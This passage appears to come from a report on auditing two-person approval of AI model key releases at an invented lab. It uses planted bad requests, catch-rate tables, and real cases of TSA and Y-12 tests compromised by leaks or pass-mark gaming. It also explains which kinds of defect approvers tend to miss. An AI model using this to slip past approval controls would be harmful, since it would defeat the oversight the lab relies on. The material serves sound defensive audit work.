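A closed ticket is weak evidence that a problem was fixed. Gomez and colleagues point to the credit agency Equifax, which in 2017 had documented risk registers and incident procedures but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator suggests asking, after a failed proficiency test, whether the laboratory has learned the lesson or put in a workaround to avoid failing again.

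The auditor should find out what the lab changed, and when, for each kind of defect that approvers or a red team exposed. The auditor should then check how approvers handle new requests with the same kind of defect but different details. If the lab has only added one project from the test to a warning list, the new requests will still get through.

### One audit of the invented lab

Suppose the audit covers six months and 1,800 requests. Every key release matches an approved request with two valid approvals in the log. The median review takes two minutes. In interviews, all 12 approvers describe the policy correctly.

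When the auditor's reviewers review 40 approved requests afresh, they would approve 27, reject one, and cannot decide on 12. For ten of those 12, they cannot tell whether the work is in the project's approved plan, as policy requires, because the portal shows the project's name but not the plan.

The auditor also plants 50 bad requests, each paired with a similar but proper one. Approvers block 28 of the 30 bad requests that are easy to spot, but only 9 of the 20 that are hard to spot.

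| Bad requests | Number | Both rejected | One rejected | Both approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 93% |
| Hard: work outside the plan | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| Hard: other defects | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 70% |

At least one approver missed the defect in 14 of the hard requests, and both approvers missed it in 11 of those. Approvers wrongly rejected only two of the 50 twins, so they weren't blocking requests just for looking like tests.

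The perfect log proves that two people voted each time. The two-minute median is ambiguous, since two minutes is long enough to read a short form but probably not to find and read a project plan. In the easy tests, approvers catch 93% of the bad requests and reject 4% of the matching proper requests, so they are evidently at least reading the form. This conclusion holds even allowing for chance, which puts the catch rate between 79% and 98%.

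The catch rate for the hard requests is 45%, with a range from 26% to 66%. Even at 66%, about a third of these requests would get through. The two ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Approvers blocked 37 of the 50 bad test requests, but the auditor can't conclude that they would stop 74% of real ones. That figure depends on the mix of easy and hard-to-spot requests in the test, and a thief would choose the hard-to-spot kind. The auditor also can't identify the weak approvers, because each voted on only about eight of the bad requests.

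Gomez and colleagues distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires sufficient evidence, from limited assurance, which an auditor gives when access or testing was restricted. Here the auditor has enough evidence for a firm opinion. That opinion should state that two people approved every recorded release, that approvers usually stop requests with visible defects, and that approval is not effective against a plausible request that conflicts with records outside the form. The lab should not rely on approval to stop such requests until new tests show that it does.

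A manager might respond by adding a third approver, but this would help less than it seems. Individual approvers caught 15% of the defects involving the plan and 60% of the other hard ones. If a third approver with the same portal did equally well on the 11 requests that the first two missed, about eight would still get through:

8 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.40 = 8.0

Even this is optimistic, because requests that fooled two people are likely to fool a third. The change would also add 300 votes a month.

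The lab could instead show the approved plan next to the request. If approvers then blocked seven in ten of the requests for work outside the plan, as they did for the other hard requests, only six of the 20 would get through. The change might not work that well, but telling nurses exactly what to verify made a similarly large difference in the simulation of wrong-patient errors. More approvers or more time might have been the better remedy if approvers had missed many unrelated defects despite having the information they needed.

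Ten new requests for work outside the plan would be enough to check the repair, because the lab is looking for a large change. If approvers still let 80% of such requests through, there is a 3% chance that they would let through five or fewer of the ten. If the rate has fallen to 30%, the chance is 95%.

### If the lab warns its approvers

A lab that wants a good report could tell approvers what to look for. Organizations under test have done this before.

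In April 2006, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security began covert tests at 14 US airports. After testers had visited the third, TSA emailed a warning to about 388 staff, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). The email described one of the testers and mentioned a boarding pass with an altered date. A senior official recalled the message 14 minutes later, but at least 187 people had read it. Nobody told the inspector general, who still had 11 airports to test. TSA denied compromising the tests and said the officer who sent the warning had not meant to tip anyone off. The inspector general replied that if TSA had suspected impostors, it would have alerted law enforcement.

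From August 2003 to May 2004, staff at San Francisco's airport followed testers on foot and by camera and told screeners when a tester was approaching, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006). The investigation began after a screener complained to management.

Suspiciously good results exposed another leak, at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The plant relied mostly on computer simulations because live exercises cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, and it used exercises to check some of the simulations. In June 2003, simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of four mock attacks. The guards won all four, and the site's manager asked for an investigation. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards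 had watched the simulations the day before. The guards' employer had also helped to plan the test. The office's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) covers another compromise of test materials at the plant, which it investigated after a real security breach there.

To help detect whether approvers have been warned about planted requests, an auditor could first run a declared exercise, in which approvers know that some requests are bad. Approvers should do at least as well in the exercise as in the live queue. If they catch half of the hard defects in the exercise but 19 of 20 similar ones in the live queue, somebody has probably warned them.

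Random timing and short notice make it harder to warn approvers about the tests. The auditor should also give approvers a confidential way to report a warning, and the contract should require the lab to disclose any leak so that the auditor can replace the remaining tests. Approvers may know that an audit is under way, but telling them which requests are tests, or what is wrong with those requests, counts as a leak.

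### The trouble with a pass mark

If a regulator or a board set a single minimum catch rate, such as 80%, a lab could meet it by planting mostly easy requests. The invented lab would fail with its 74%. But if it had planted 67 easy requests and five hard ones, the same approvers would probably have blocked about 65 of the 72, and the lab could have truthfully reported 90%.

Many forensic laboratories buy their proficiency tests from Collaborative Testing Services. The company's president spoke of commercial pressure to make the tests easier, according to a draft of the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Optimizing Human Performance in Crime Laboratories through Testing and Feedback* (2016). In slides published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the company wrote that "Easy tests are favored by the community" because the stakes are high. The company usually treats the most common answer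 as the correct one. If laboratories disagree about a sample, people tend to blame the test, even when the sample faithfully copies a difficult original.

Setting a pass mark can also lead examiners to inflate scores. The Center for Public Integrity's *More fudging on Energy Department guard force tests* reports that the unit guarding the US energy secretary scored well partly because examiners gave the guards advance notice and drilled them on the answers. The guards also automatically passed sections they had not completed. The department's inspector general concluded that the unit's actual abilities were unknown.

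For tests that look for the limits of a method, the commission's draft says, "A low rate of failure indicates an inadequate test." To estimate how often examiners make mistakes in ordinary work, the draft recommends using samples like those in ordinary cases, with separate error rates where difficulty differs. It also warns against treating errors on very hard tests as the error rate for routine work.

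The auditor should set the difficulty of the test requests and report results separately for each grade of difficulty. Before testing, the lab should write down the miss rate it can tolerate in each grade, given its other defences. If both approvers miss the same kind of defect more than once, the lab should fix the cause and test again, whatever the total score. If approvers catch everything, the next set of requests should be harder. A minimum score for the easy requests still makes sense, because approval is hardly a safeguard if approvers miss a third of them.

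### Who should see the results

A list of the false requests that got through would help a thief, but if the company keeps everything secret, nobody outside can judge its claims. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. They would let the company correct factual errors first, but not influence the conclusions.

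GAO similarly published a version of its classified report on TSA's covert tests that omits the test results and details of screening procedures but keeps the criticism of how TSA fixes vulnerabilities.

The Forensic Science Regulator advises laboratories to share proficiency test results with all staff so they can learn from them, and not to use the results to manage individuals. An AI lab can explain each defect to all its approvers once the tests that use it have ended, without telling managers how individuals voted. The board and any regulator that can keep the findings confidential need to see them in full, including the hard requests that succeeded.

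The public summary could give the number of tests, who wrote them, the mix of easy and hard requests, the auditor's opinion and whether the fixes passed new tests. The lab might reasonably withhold the catch rate for hard requests until it has fixed the weakness. But it would have to say so, because publishing only the 93% for easy requests would mislead readers.

### How often to repeat the tests

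Gomez and colleagues report that internal auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year, and they suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents. They also describe rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance about a new problem. A lab could have a full outside audit of its approvals every year, submit its own test requests throughout the year, and order a rapid review when something goes wrong.

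A change in the lab can make a test result obsolete. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Financial auditors face a similar problem when they test a control months before the end of the year. PCAOB inspectors faulted audit teams that updated such tests only by asking questions, even where responsibility for reviews and approvals had changed.

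The auditor of the invented lab should therefore list the changes that would invalidate the opinion, such as a new portal or a surge of requests from AI agents. After any such change, the lab should plant a small new set of requests before it relies on the old catch rate.
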